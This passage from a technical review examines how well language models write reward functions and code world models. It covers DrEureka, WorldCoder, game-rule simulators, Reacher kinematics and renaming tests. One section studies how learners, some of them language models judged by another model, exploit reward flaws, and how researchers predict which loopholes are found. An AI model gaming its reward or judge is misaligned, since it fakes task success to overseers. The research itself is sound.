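None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but this is weaker evidence against refinement than it sounds, because the strong models' first attempts left the test little room to detect a difference. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four of the ten runs improved and six stayed the same. The test measures how often randomly flipping the signs of the differences would give a result at least as extreme. Four non-zero differences have 16 possible sign combinations, two of which are that extreme, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.125. Multiplying by six for the correction gives 0.75, the published value.

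Trial and error without diagnosis also did well. In one control, Haiku wrote two candidate reward functions from the fuller prompt. It then twice revised the one that did better in short training runs, using only numerical results. The selected rewards averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, at least as good as diagnosis with the same budget. Haiku evidently wrote good reward functions often, but training runs were needed to identify them.

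All these controls leave T unchanged, and Wang and colleagues note that the models may have seen MiniGrid during training. The results are therefore much more direct evidence about documentation and coding habits than about missing dynamics.

### GPT-4's ranges for friction, mass and gravity

An earlier experiment asked a language model about physical quantities directly. A policy trained in a simulator with one fixed value for friction may fail on a real floor, so engineers often vary such parameters during training, a technique called domain randomization. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy doesn't transfer to the real robot, and if they are too wide, it may learn nothing useful. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, had GPT-4 choose the ranges:

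1. Eureka's search produces a reward function and a first policy, with added instructions to keep the robot's movements safe and smooth.
2. A script changes one physical parameter at a time in the simulator and records the lowest and highest values at which this policy still works.
3. GPT-4 receives the parameters' names and these limits. It chooses which parameters to vary and how widely, with a reason for each. Ma and colleagues collected 16 such sets of ranges.
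4. New policies train with each set, and the researchers run them on a real robot.

The main test used the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, on a five-metre track with a target speed of 2 metres per second.

| Reward and parameter ranges | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Human-written reward and ranges | 1.32 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 sets | 1.83 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 sets | 1.66 |
| DrEureka's reward, no variation | 1.21 |
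| DrEureka's reward, human-chosen ranges | 1.35 |
| DrEureka's reward, full measured limits | 1.43 |
| DrEureka's reward, random choices within the limits | 0.98 |
| DrEureka's reward, GPT-4's choices without the limits | 0.09 |
| Eureka's reward without safety instructions or variation | 0.00 |

GPT-4's ranges did much better than random choices within the same limits, but they depended heavily on the simulator's measurements. Without those measurements, 15 of the 16 policies moved so dangerously that the researchers recorded their speed as zero, and the average implies that the remaining one walked at about 1.4 metres per second. The result was just as bad when GPT-4 received the much wider limits of the script's original search, which allowed the robot's centre of mass to shift by up to 10 metres. Knowing the robot's approximate size is enough to rule out nearly all of that range.

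Ma and colleagues use this failure to argue that GPT-4 had not memorized the human-chosen ranges from public code. If it had, it could have produced sensible values without the measured limits. The argument is reasonable, but the failure is also evidence against GPT-4 having detailed physical knowledge. That evidence is weaker because the measured limits depend partly on what one particular policy can tolerate, which can't be worked out from general physics.

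GPT-4 gave plausible reasons for its choices but less plausible numbers. It suggested small changes to gravity to imitate slopes, which is sound because a slope tilts gravity relative to the ground, but its range of ±0.2 corresponds to a slope of only about one degree. It varied friction between 0.5 and 5 to cover tiles, grass and dirt, although coefficients for rubber on ordinary ground are rarely much above 1. It also changed the robot's mass by between −2 and 2 to imitate light payloads, but the negative values can't represent a payload, which only adds mass.

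For six of the 13 parameters, the upper limit in this published example is exactly half the upper limit GPT-4 received. A crude rule that halves every range might therefore have done nearly as well, but the comparisons for the walking robot don't include such a rule. GPT-4's advantage over random choices could come from physical knowledge or from a habit of choosing moderate values.

GPT-4's explanation also did not match the effect of its code in a reward it wrote for a harder task, balancing on a yoga ball. GPT-4 replaced a constant height bonus with exp((height − threshold)/10) and explained that this would make the reward smoother. At 10 centimetres above the threshold the new expression equals 1.01, so the bonus is still practically constant. The average task score rose from 115 to 407 anyway, presumably because GPT-4 had also changed the weights of the terms.

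### Predicting how a reward will be exploited

A more direct way to test foresight is to ask a model, before any training, to predict what an agent will do with the reward the model has just written. The closest example appears to be *RF-Agent*, in which the model considers how an expert would perform the task, then scores how likely its reward is to produce an expert-level policy. The model doesn't have to predict how an agent might exploit the reward. The search uses the score to decide which rewards to develop, mainly in the early stages, when most of them still fail. Removing the score and another component together made the results worse, so the score's own effect is unknown.

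Other systems let a model revise the reward after seeing the behaviour it produces. In *RDA* (2026), GPT-5 does this by analysing videos of the trained robot. Li and colleagues report that, on humanoid tasks, GPT-4.1 scored RDA's policies 0.70 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for those from a version of Eureka that used only numerical feedback. The result suggests that models can recognize some faults once they see the behaviour, which takes much less knowledge of T than predicting it.

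Researchers have also begun to predict exploitation themselves, in settings where the learner is a language model. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies training in which another language model judges the answers. For each kind of bad answer, the researchers measured how often the untrained learner produces it, p̂, and how often the judge wrongly accepts it, FPR. The expected number of wrongly rewarded answers in a training step with N answers is N × p̂ × FPR. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of answers and that the judge accepts half the time is rewarded about 1.3 times per step. A pattern that the judge always accepts but that appears once in a million answers is almost never rewarded. Before training, the researchers correctly predicted the dominant exploit in three of the four runs in which they had blocked one pattern, while the judge's error rate alone did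 not predict it in any of them.

The calculation fits the DoorKey example, where a bonus for holding the key has no effect until the agent happens to pick one up. A flaw in the reward matters only if the learner finds it. *SimHack* (2026) uses a few earlier training runs to predict the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts exploit the reward. In both studies, the predictions come from measurements of the learner, not from the reward's author.

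A test of the model that wrote the reward code could use two versions of DoorKey, the ordinary one and one in which the key crumbles after four steps. The model would receive the rules of each version and the same reward function, which gives a bonus of 0.2 per step for holding the key, and predict how a trained agent will behave. It would predict trouble in both versions if it relies on the rule against per-step bonuses, but only in the ordinary version if it works out the consequences.

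## Writing the dynamics themselves as a program

A reward function can work even if its author knows little about T, but a simulator has to contain T. Anyone with access to the environment can take the same action there and in the simulator, then compare the next states. This makes a code world model a much more direct test than a reward function of whether a language model models the dynamics.

In a small environment, researchers can compare every transition. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, did this for a tic-tac-toe simulator that a language model had written. Across 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 transitions, the only disagreement was that the program still listed legal moves after a game had ended, and a planner never uses that list. A single DoorKey layout would be even easier to check in full, because it has at most 3,472 state-action pairs.

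The model may well have recalled this program, since tic-tac-toe code is common on the internet. Larger environments have too many states to check one by one, so researchers have to test a sample, which may leave out the transitions that the program gets wrong.

### WorldCoder's cycle of testing and repair

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, described a cycle that later systems adapted. WorldCoder used GPT-4 and worked as follows:

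1. The agent takes at least ten actions and stores every transition: the state, the action, the next state, the reward, and whether the agent reached the goal.
2. GPT-4 receives a random selection of these transitions and writes two Python functions, one for the next state and one for the reward.
3. A computer runs both functions on every stored transition. If any prediction is wrong, GPT-4 receives the program and the transitions that contradict it, and debugs the code.
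4. A planner uses the program to choose actions, apart from 5% that it picks at random. If a new transition contradicts the program, GPT-4 repairs it again.

The test in step 3 requires the program's transition function T̂ to satisfy T̂(s, a) = s′ for every stored transition, with a matching condition for the reward. Tang and colleagues also require what they call optimism, which means that, according to the program, some sequence of actions must lead from the start to a positive reward.

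DoorKey shows why optimism helps. Before the agent has touched the key, a program that treats the locked door as a wall fits all the data, but it offers no route to the goal, so GPT-4 has to write another. The natural guess is that the key opens the door, which the agent can then test. WorldCoder did learn DoorKey, as one of five MiniGrid environments, but GPT-4 had little to guess, because the goal it received was "use the key to open the door and get to the goal" and each door in the state had a field for whether it was locked.

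Tang and colleagues also prove that if the planner is optimal and every repair meets both requirements, the agent reaches the goal within D × (K + 1) actions. D is the length of the longest of the shortest paths between any two states. K is the size of the largest set of transitions in which no transition follows from the others, given the programs under consideration. The bound holds because each plan either succeeds or produces a counterexample that the earlier ones did not imply, and there can be at most K such counterexamples.

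For unrestricted Python, however, this guarantee is weak. A program can contain a special case for any single transition, so no transition can be inferred from the others, and K is at least the number of state-action pairs. In practice WorldCoder learned much faster because GPT-4 tends to write sensible programs, a tendency that comes from its training rather than from the agent's observations.

The results on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, fit this explanation. After 50 actions, WorldCoder had a program that also worked on levels with more boxes, whereas conventional reinforcement learning needed over a million steps for basic levels. Tang and colleagues write that GPT-4 almost surely knew Sokoban already, but that knowledge was not enough for it to play well. When GPT-4 chose the moves itself, it solved only about 15% of basic levels.

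AlfWorld, a simulated household, provides better evidence of learning from data. WorldCoder's program grew to more than 250 lines there, and some rules appeared only after the agent's actions had failed. For example, GPT-4 added rules that the agent cannot take an object out of a closed container or pick something up while holding something else. These rules are common in games, so GPT-4 may have already learned them in training. Still, the observations determined which rules went into the program.

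### Ten games with written rules

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, applied this approach to two-player games, some with chance and hidden cards. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the program from the rules in English and recordings of five games. A script turned each recorded transition into tests of the program's predictions. When a test failed, Gemini received the error and revised its code, up to a limit of 500 calls. The search kept several versions of the program and favoured those that passed more tests or had been revised fewer times.

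Lehrach and colleagues invented four of the ten games, so that no code for them could be in the training data. They measured each program's accuracy on 10,000 transitions from new games.

| Game | Invented for the study | Accuracy on new games | Average calls to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 100% | 2.0 |
| Connect Four | No | 100% | 2.0 |
| Backgammon | No | 99.9% | 16.8 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | Yes | 100% | 2.4 |
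| Generalized chess | Yes | 100% | 5.2 |
| Leduc poker | No | 99.8% | 4.4 |
| Bargaining | No | 98.3% | 23.0 |
| Quadranto | Yes | 100% | 6.0 |
| Hand of War | Yes | 98.1% | 144.0 |
| Gin rummy | No | 74.6% | 500.0 |

Gemini did no worse on the invented games than on the existing ones, which is evidence that the programs did not come mainly from recall. The only real failure was gin rummy, a well-known card game. Lehrach and colleagues attribute the failure to the game's scoring, which has several stages that depend on each other. The length and complexity of the rules evidently mattered more than whether Gemini had seen the game before.

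Gemini always received the rules, so these results show how well it translates rules into code. They are good results, since no existing program could have supplied the rules of generalized chess. They provide little evidence about whether Gemini can infer rules from recordings, because the recordings were used mostly to catch mistakes.

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, as happened in a harder version of the hidden-card games where the recordings never included the hidden information. Gemini had to write a function that reconstructs a hidden history consistent with what a player has seen. For Bargaining, the reconstructions matched every observation in the five recorded games, but only 67% of those in new games.

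### Predicting each step directly

Lehrach and colleagues then tested the programs in play against Gemini itself. A standard planner, Monte Carlo tree search, chose each move by trying out continuations in the program, while Gemini had the same rules and recordings but chose its moves directly. In generalized chess the planner won all 200 games, 189 of them by forfeit, which usually indicates that Gemini made an illegal move. Yet the program Gemini wrote for the same game, which includes a function listing the legal moves, made no errors on the test transitions. Some forfeits may reflect trouble with the format for entering moves, particularly in backgammon, where Gemini forfeited every game.

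Playing against a planner that has the true rules is a better test of the program. The planner with Gemini's program won 67 games of generalized chess against that opponent, lost 60 and drew the rest.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a language model to simulate three small worlds: a software team's backlog, a shared orchard and a hospital's triage queue. Qwen2.5 7B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, received the written rules in both cases. It either wrote a simulator once or predicted each next state itself, starting each step from its previous prediction. The researchers' company, Quome, develops a framework for building such simulators.

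The simulators reproduced all 24 test sequences of 20 steps exactly, and the direct predictions reproduced none. On average, the direct predictions first went wrong at step 1.4 in the backlog world, 2.0 in triage and 11.2 in the orchard. If each prediction is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of t correct steps is (1 − ε)ᵗ. With an error rate of 5%, the chance of getting all 20 steps right is 36%. An even chance requires an error rate of about 3.4%.

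A program makes the same prediction every time, so a correct one stays correct over any number of steps. The model has to get each rule right only once, while writing, and tests can catch some of its mistakes. This helps anybody who needs a simulator, but it also means a correct program shows little about whether the model could work out the consequences of an action by itself. Qwen had the rules and could express them in Python, but still failed to apply them reliably from one step to the next. Larger models would presumably make fewer errors.

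The difference carried over to planning. In the backlog world, a planner that looked three steps ahead scored 7.5 with the model-written program, the same as with the true simulator. A simple rule without lookahead scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8. A planner that looked two steps ahead using Qwen's direct predictions scored 0. Some of that failure may be due to formatting, because the software treated any reply it couldn't read as a prediction of no change.

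Robot programmers have begun to use the same idea. In *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026), a coding agent first writes a program that predicts what each motion command should change in the scene. It tests its candidate skills in this program before running trials in the environment. If a trial fails, the agent can see which predicted fact was wrong.

### A memorizer that passes the rollout test

A control used by Schwoebel and colleagues shows that exact agreement over 20 steps needn't be strong evidence that a program contains the right rules. The control is a nearest-neighbour memorizer that stores 10,000 transitions from random play. Given a new state and action, it returns the result of the most similar stored case.

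The memorizer contains no rules, but it reproduced all 8 test sequences exactly. Ordinary sequences consist mostly of common states, for which it had stored answers. Schwoebel and colleagues also tested transitions chosen to exercise every branch of the dynamics, such as what happens when a queue is empty. The memorizer got only 30% of these right, while the model-written program got all of them right.

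The comparison shows that a test should cover every branch. But the program had an advantage because Qwen had received the written rules and the memorizer only examples, so the result isn't evidence that language models learn dynamics better from the same data.

In Schwoebel and colleagues' framework, "verified" means that a program runs and respects declared constraints, such as a quantity never becoming negative. When a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, all of them passed these checks, but none was correct on every branch.

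### A rule that random games rarely trigger

Lehrach and colleagues tested their programs on randomly played games during the writing process. Aguilar Martín asked whether a program that scores 100% on such a test is good enough for planning. The experiment used Lehrach and colleagues' generalized chess, in which each side has infantry, cavalry and a general on a 5×5 board. A player wins by capturing the opposing general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins.

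The rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, about 2.5%. Planners reach the move limit much more often, in 28% of games in one measurement and 43% in another. Aguilar Martín says the rule decides about half of competently played games, which must be too high if no more than 43% reach the limit.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from rules that omitted this rule and 20 from the complete rules. For each program that passed, a planner using it then played against a planner using the true rules. To isolate the effect of the omission, Aguilar Martín also tested a hand-written program that was exact except for the missing rule. In the table, a draw counts as half a win.

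| Program the planner used | Programs that passed the test | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| True rules | Not applicable | 49.5% |
| Hand-written, without the rule | Not applicable | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, incomplete rules | 9 of 20 | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, complete rules | 20 of 20 | 47.1% |

The omission alone thus caused a drop of 9.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.5 to 11.7. GPT-5.4-mini's programs did worse than the hand-written one, probably because they had other faults too. The program was still at least 98% accurate on the states that its own planner visited, because the missing rule affects only the last position of a long game.

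For all nine programs that passed, the rule had decided none of the games in the test sample. When the rule had decided at least one game, a program without it could not reach 100%.

How often this happens is easy to calculate. If the rule decides a random game with probability r, a game fails to reveal it with probability 1 − r. For N independent games, the chance that none reveals it is

P(miss) = (1 − r)ᴺ.

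If a rule comes up in 2.5% of games (r = 2.5%), the chance that it never comes up is 0.60 in 20 games, 0.08 in 100 games and 0.006 in 200 games. Keeping that chance below 1% takes 182 games, or about 4,600 for a rule that comes up once in 1,000 games.

Multiplying P(miss) by the loss from omitting the rule gives the expected loss, which for this rule is about 5 points with 20 games and less than 0.1 with 200. Omitting a rule does serious harm only if the rule is rare in random play but common in competent play, and Aguilar Martín had trouble finding one. Among six other candidate rules for Connect Four and generalized chess, every one that strongly affected play also decided at least 12% of random games. When the programs came from complete rules, those that passed were also almost entirely correct on the states that planners visit. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can occur,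 but not how often.

Testing on competent play can expose errors in fewer games than testing on random play. Aguilar Martín built an artificial game, Beacon, whose last round random players almost never reach. A program with a deliberate error in that round passed 8,156 checks over 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 games with a game between competent planners exposed the error.

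A transition test of any size also misses errors in what an agent observes, because T describes only how the state changes. In a version of tic-tac-toe that hides the centre cell from both players, a model wrote perfect transitions whether or not the prompt mentioned the hidden cell. When the prompt didn't mention it, the model's function for what the players see was right only 2% of the time. Similarly, a DoorKey simulator could have perfect transitions and still show the agent the wrong part of the grid.

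### Whether models only translate rules

Aguilar Martín concludes that language models translate rules into code and do not infer rules that nobody stated. Part of this is true of any learner, because if a rule never shows up in the sample, programs with and without it make identical predictions for every recorded transition. Only background knowledge or the prompt could then give a reason to prefer one program.

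Models can also miss a rule that does appear in their sample games. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 started with incomplete rules and 200 random games, and received 200 new games for each of up to six repairs. The rule should come up about 35 times in 1,400 games, but all 20 programs still lacked it, as did all 20 from GPT-5.4-mini.

Aguilar Martín then found a flaw in this experiment. The error messages cut off each failure after 200 characters and never gave the correct result. The prompt also showed only the first 30 recorded transitions, none of which could come from the 100th move. The model therefore received hardly any information about the rule, even though the rule was in the test data.

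A second run corrected the messages so that they stated, for example, that the correct payoffs were 1 and −1 where the program had returned 0 for both players. All 12 new programs, six from each model, still lacked the rule. In nine, the model had fixed nearly everything else, reaching an accuracy of about 99.9%. In the other three, the repairs had damaged the rest of the program. When the prompt included the rule, the model wrote it correctly without any repairs.

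This is good evidence that the models did not infer the rule, but weaker evidence that they couldn't. The written rules conflicted with the data, and the models were instructed to implement the rules. In one of two trials, Claude Sonnet identified the mismatched results but concluded that calling the game a draw "already matched the specification". A human programmer might do the same and report the data as faulty. Distinguishing inability from instruction-following would require a prompt stating that the rules may be incomplete.

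The evidence is also limited to one added rule in one game. Nearly all of it comes from two models in the GPT-5.4 family, with three more runs on Qwen3-Coder and the two on Claude Sonnet. Aguilar Martín calls the general claim a conjecture and acknowledges that stronger models or coding agents may refute it.

Tests without any written rules avoid the conflict but are harder. Given only recorded games, the model wrote a passing program in two of five attempts at generalized tic-tac-toe, where it could draw on knowledge of similar games. It never succeeded with generalized chess or with Trike, a little-known board game. When first asked about Trike's rules, the model responded that it did not reliably know them, but the code it then wrote contained definite, incorrect rules.

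Schwoebel and colleagues ran a similar test on the backlog world. Qwen's program predicted every test transition when Qwen was given the written rules, but only 43% when it was given just recorded transitions. Two larger models did no better, at 33% and 43%. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute this to the data. The number of new bugs depends on accumulated debt through `debt // 4`, which rounds down to zero whenever debt is below 4, so a model can't infer the rule from a record with little debt.

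That can't be the whole explanation, because even the best program reproduced only about 90% of the transitions in the prompt. Missing evidence and poor use of the available evidence both seem to have contributed. However, the inferred rules did carry over to larger numbers. The first program remained 43% accurate when the quantities were ten times larger, while a neural network trained on the same transitions fell from 40% to zero.

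Choosing actions well can supply the missing evidence. Schwoebel and colleagues listed 108 possible versions of the backlog rules and eliminated any that a transition contradicted. Random actions failed to identify the right version in two of five cases. A policy that chose the action that would best separate the remaining versions always succeeded, after 11.2 transitions on average. People wrote the list and an ordinary algorithm did the elimination, so the result shows the value of experiments but doesn't test what language models can infer. Pinductor (Six and colleagues) and the ARC-AGI-3 games, where nobody states the rules, do test that.

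A model can fail to translate known rules into a correct program, even when it doesn't have to infer any of them. When Schwoebel and colleagues gave Qwen full text descriptions of worlds with more and more interacting rules, its accuracy fell from 100% with four rules to 53% with eight and 15% with 16.

### A fingertip that moves as a free point

In the games above, a missing rule affects a few positions, but a program for a physical system can have entirely the wrong structure and still predict most single steps fairly well. In *VisualPatchWorld*, Bai and Xiong (2026) found an example in Reacher, a simulated two-link arm that moves in a plane. The recorded state includes both joint angles and the fingertip's position.

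If the links have lengths l₁ and l₂ and the joints have angles θ₁ and θ₂, the fingertip is at

x = l₁ cos θ₁ + l₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)
y = l₁ sin θ₁ + l₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂).

Bai and Xiong tested six earlier methods for writing code world models, including WorldCoder and the method of Lehrach and colleagues, with three language models. Every program updated the fingertip's x and y directly, as if the fingertip were a point that could move freely, instead of calculating its position from the joints (forward kinematics).

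Adjusting the constants in such a program can't repair it. Suppose both links have length 1 and the straight arm points right. Turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians moves the fingertip up by 0.20. If the arm points up, the same turn moves the fingertip to the left. A program that adds a constant multiple of the turn to y can match the first case, but will then be wrong in the second.

In Bai and Xiong's own method, VisualPatchWorld, the language model is given 16 example transitions and writes six programs that must differ in structure. A conventional optimizer then fits each program's constants to all the training data, and the method keeps the program that best predicts held-out sequences of five steps. The table gives the share of Reacher tasks that a planner solved with each kind of program.

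| Program | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts that nothing changes | 16.4% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Best of the six earlier methods | 36.4% | 49.6% | 16.4% |
| Six structures with fitted constants | 16.4% | 83.6% | 49.2% |
| The same, with a list of mechanisms | 84.4% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| The same, after further revision | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only five of the 18 combinations of an earlier method and a language model beat the program that predicts no change. In another task, picking up a cube, that program succeeded 69.2% of the time because the planner's default action often works by itself. Planning success is therefore hard to interpret without such a baseline.

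The list of mechanisms is the most informative part of the experiment. Before seeing any environment, each language model wrote 24 general laws from standard courses in mechanics and robotics. Adding this list to the prompt raised Qwen3-Coder's result from 16.4% to 84.4%. The model already had the knowledge it needed but did not apply it to the recorded transitions until the list was in the prompt. Asking for laws from robotics was also a hint, though a very general one.

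These results also qualify Aguilar Martín's conclusion. Nobody told the models how the arm moves, and Qwen3.5 reached 83.6% even without the list. It had to recognize a known law in the data, which is a modest form of rule inference. Giving the win to the player with more pieces is also a familiar idea, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain why the models missed that rule. The difference in prompts might explain it, since VisualPatchWorld prompts models for competing explanations of the data and gives them no written rules to defer to.

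Contact between objects remained difficult. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, none of the first programs moved the block usefully. When Bai and Xiong asked a model for separate code to handle contact, that code treated the block as a circle and rotated it about the wrong point. In a further revision, the models wrote and tested general collision code, and an analysis script extracted the block's shape from the recordings. This raised success from at most 23% to between 51% and 90%, depending on the language model. The researchers had designed the script to look for contact shapes and joint limits, so they supplied part of the insight.

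### Learning rules from few observations

The revision step in VisualPatchWorld also gives rare situations, such as the moment of contact, the same weight as common ones when it scores a program. Otherwise the many uneventful transitions would hide an error in how the program models contact, as they hid the missing chess rule. *Mind-Studio* (2026) addresses the same problem before any code is written, by selecting unusual transitions from the recordings and putting them in the prompt.

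OneLife, introduced by Khan and colleagues in 2025, uses unguided exploration to learn the rules of environments that involve chance. According to Bai and Xiong, it works with little exploration and writes separate laws that each apply only under certain conditions. For example, a law about toggling a locked door with the key in hand applies only to that situation, so a few relevant transitions can support or refute it. OneLife therefore counts against a blanket claim that models can only translate, but it still has no evidence for laws about events that never occurred during exploration.

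Contradictions between old and new data can also point to something missing from the state. *Schema* (2026) describes a system called Alice, which looks for revisions that explain a new transition but fail on earlier ones. It treats them as a sign that the program does not distinguish between two situations, and explores further to find the difference. The door that relocks after three steps would produce this pattern, because a revision that locks the door immediately explains the step when it locked but not the steps when it stayed open.

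## Tests on disguised, altered and unfamiliar environments

Even when a model writes a simulator that passes every test, the rules may come from games in its training data. To check for this, researchers can remove the meaningful names without changing the dynamics, change the dynamics under the same names, or build a game in which both are new. Both good and bad results can be misleading in each of these tests.

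| Change to DoorKey | Question | How a good result can mislead | How a bad result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key becomes a "dax" and the door a "wug" | Does the model depend on the names? | It may recognize the puzzle from its layout or its actions | Names carry useful information, and odd labels may be hard to read |
| The door locks again after three steps | Does the model follow the new rule or the one it remembers? | The old plan may still work | The altered puzzle may be harder for everyone |
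| An unpublished game replaces DoorKey | Can the model work out rules by itself? | The game may consist of familiar mechanisms | The model may know the rules but explore or plan badly |

### Programs without meaningful names

The names in a program don't affect how it runs. Replacing `door` with `x7` throughout the DoorKey simulator changes none of its predictions. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, used this fact to test whether language models trace a program or recognize it. They gave four models Python programs with inputs and asked for the outputs. 37 of the programs came from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes with descriptive names, and 96 came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems whose solutions mostly use names of one or two letters.

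Le and colleagues then renamed everything in four ways. The table gives the average accuracy of GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Names in the program | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Placeholders, such as `var1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Strings that look almost alike | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Medical terms, such as `adrenaline_fd` | 83.3% | 81.1% |
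| Misleading, such as `compute_max` for a sum | 81.1% | 87.2% |

A model that only traced the code would score the same in every row, so the names had some effect. But simple reliance on their meaning doesn't explain the pattern. Placeholders and lookalike strings are equally meaningless, yet scores were six or seven points lower with the lookalike strings, presumably because they make it hard to keep track of which variable is which, as they would for people. And if the models were guessing results from the names, misleading names should have lowered scores the most, but on LiveCodeBench they lowered them the least.

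In another experiment, Le and colleagues tested for memorized answers by changing each program's input so that the correct output changed too, then counting how often a model still gave the old output. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick did this nine times with the original names, five times with lookalike names and three times with misleading ones. GPT-4o also showed the effect clearly, but DeepSeek V3 didn't show it at all. The counts are small, but they probably understate the role of memory, because they include only cases where a remembered output overrode the new input. With the original input, a remembered output would look like a correct answer.

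Names mattered far more when GPT-4o had to explain what a program is for. One ClassEval program implements the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognized the game in the original code, but after the renaming it described the grid updates line by line without identifying the game. Its score for summarizing whole classes, as judged by GPT-4o itself, fell from 87.3% to 58.7%. GPT-4o could still predict the output of most renamed programs, so a model can often follow a simulator's steps without identifying the environment being simulated.

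### Pinductor and the names in MiniGrid

Pinductor, the system that Six and colleagues built, has to write the simulator itself, from observations alone. It works as follows:

1. A language model, usually Qwen 3.6 Plus, receives a short description of the task, recorded episodes (ten for each MiniGrid task) and a code template. The template lists the parts of a state, the types of object and the actions, but not what any action does. The recordings show the agent's 3×3 view after every action, never the full state.
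2. The model writes four functions, which give the starting state, the next state, the observation and the reward.
3. A particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the hidden state, runs the program alongside the recorded actions. A guess gains weight in proportion to exp(−d/κ), where d is the distance between the predicted and the recorded view, and κ sets how much a mismatch counts.
4. The model receives the program's score and its worst mismatches, and revises the code. A planner then plays three episodes with the chosen program, with another round of revision after each.

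Six and colleagues gave the template's classes generic names in Block, a puzzle in which a gripper stacks six blocks. From a single request, 55% of 20 programs then matched the environment exactly, compared with 36% of 50 before the change. The error ranges overlap, so the renaming had no detectable effect. But Pinductor earned less reward across the MiniGrid tasks when they replaced meaningful names of environments and objects with less informative labels.

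POMDP Coder, an earlier system that Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, is given the hidden states after each episode. Its performance fell less under the same change, and on some tasks it did better with the uninformative labels. The names therefore seem to matter most when the data is incomplete, as one would expect if the model uses background knowledge sensibly. That knowledge may be specific to MiniGrid, though. In this test, the outputs of 48 of 50 Pinductor runs and 35 of 50 POMDP Coder runs explicitly mentioned it. As Six and colleagues point out, a mention doesn't show that the model relied on what it remembered. It may not even show that the model recognized MiniGrid, because the standard template uses class names such as `MinigridState`.

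The task description also contains a lot of information. Without it, the average reward fell from 0.58 to 0.38 in an empty room with the goal in a random corner, from 0.36 to 0.24 in a locked-door puzzle like DoorKey, and from 0.59 to zero in Lava, where the agent must find the gap in a wall of lava.

### First attempts and the full loop

If the model simply recalled a MiniGrid simulator, its first program should work about as well as its last. Six and colleagues compared the two:

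| Environment | Episodes won after one request | Episodes won with the full loop | First programs that matched exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 8% | 83% | 5 of 50 |
| Locked door | 11% | 53% | 5 of 46 |
| Four rooms | 5% | 80% | 40 of 49 |

Six and colleagues conclude that the model proposes programs from its prior knowledge and the data is then used to choose between them. The Lava results support this, but the four-room result doesn't, because most of the first programs already had exactly the right transitions, observations and rewards, and the agent still almost never won with them. They blame the particle filter and the planner, but with the same filter and planner, the agent won 80% of episodes using correct hand-written models. The fault may lie in the function for the starting state, which has to guess where the walls are and wasn't included in the comparison with the true environment.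 A model that had memorized MiniGrid's rules perfectly could have produced the same low win rate.

Winning doesn't require a correct program either. In Lava, half of the final programs treated lava as an obstacle instead of a place where the episode ends. They still earned 0.46 on average, compared with 0.51 for the exact programs, because the error doesn't affect an agent that stays away from lava.

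In Block, the recordings leave one rule unsettled. The gripper stops at the end of the row, but the 780 recorded steps include no attempt to move it further, so a gripper that wraps around to the far column fits the data equally well. After working through the recordings, eight of ten runs had the right rule and two had the wrong one, so the model's background knowledge must have determined which rule it chose. Playing the game supplied evidence but didn't reliably help. The two wrong programs stayed wrong, three correct ones became wrong, and only one of those three recovered. Every episode played with a wrong program earned nothing.

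In a last test, Six and colleagues showed the model sequences of actions and observations, with no description, reward or environment name, and asked what was going on. In most runs on the locked-door puzzle, the model worked out which numbers stood for the key, the shut door and the open door, and which action operated the door. On Block, it identified the blocks, the stacks and the pick-up and put-down actions, and worked out that the gripper sees only one stack at a time. Block is the better evidence because Six and colleagues wrote this version themselves, although stacking blocks is a classic planning puzzle. The model never identified lava as dangerous, since the sequences didn't show rewards or the ends of episodes, and it never recognized a version of Minesweeper that consisted of strings of zeros and ones.

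### Plans with anonymous symbols

A planning study shows that a drop in performance is easy to misread. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems from ten planning domains. Each problem came with a formal description of what every action requires and changes. The model wrote plans rather than code, and a checker ran each plan to see whether it reached the goal.

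Belcamino and colleagues found that 82.9% of the plans worked when names were meaningful. When they replaced the names with symbols such as `a_0` and `p_3` in both training and testing, the share fell to 71.4%. In a domain called Maintenance, it fell from 98% to zero.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model planned by association with familiar words, because a purely cosmetic change had a similar effect. When Belcamino and colleagues kept the names but removed the time stamps, brackets and end marker from the plans, success fell to 72.2%, almost as far as it had with anonymous symbols. In Blocksworld, another block-stacking puzzle, the cosmetic change lowered success from 90% to 4%, while anonymous symbols raised it to 100%. Results for single domains are also unstable, with one training run per condition. The ordinary model scored 96%, 50% and 90% on Blocksworld after one,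 two and three passes through the data. Anonymizing also removed consistency along with meaning. They chose new symbols for every problem, so `a_0` could stand for different actions in different problems, and the model couldn't learn a stable use for any symbol.

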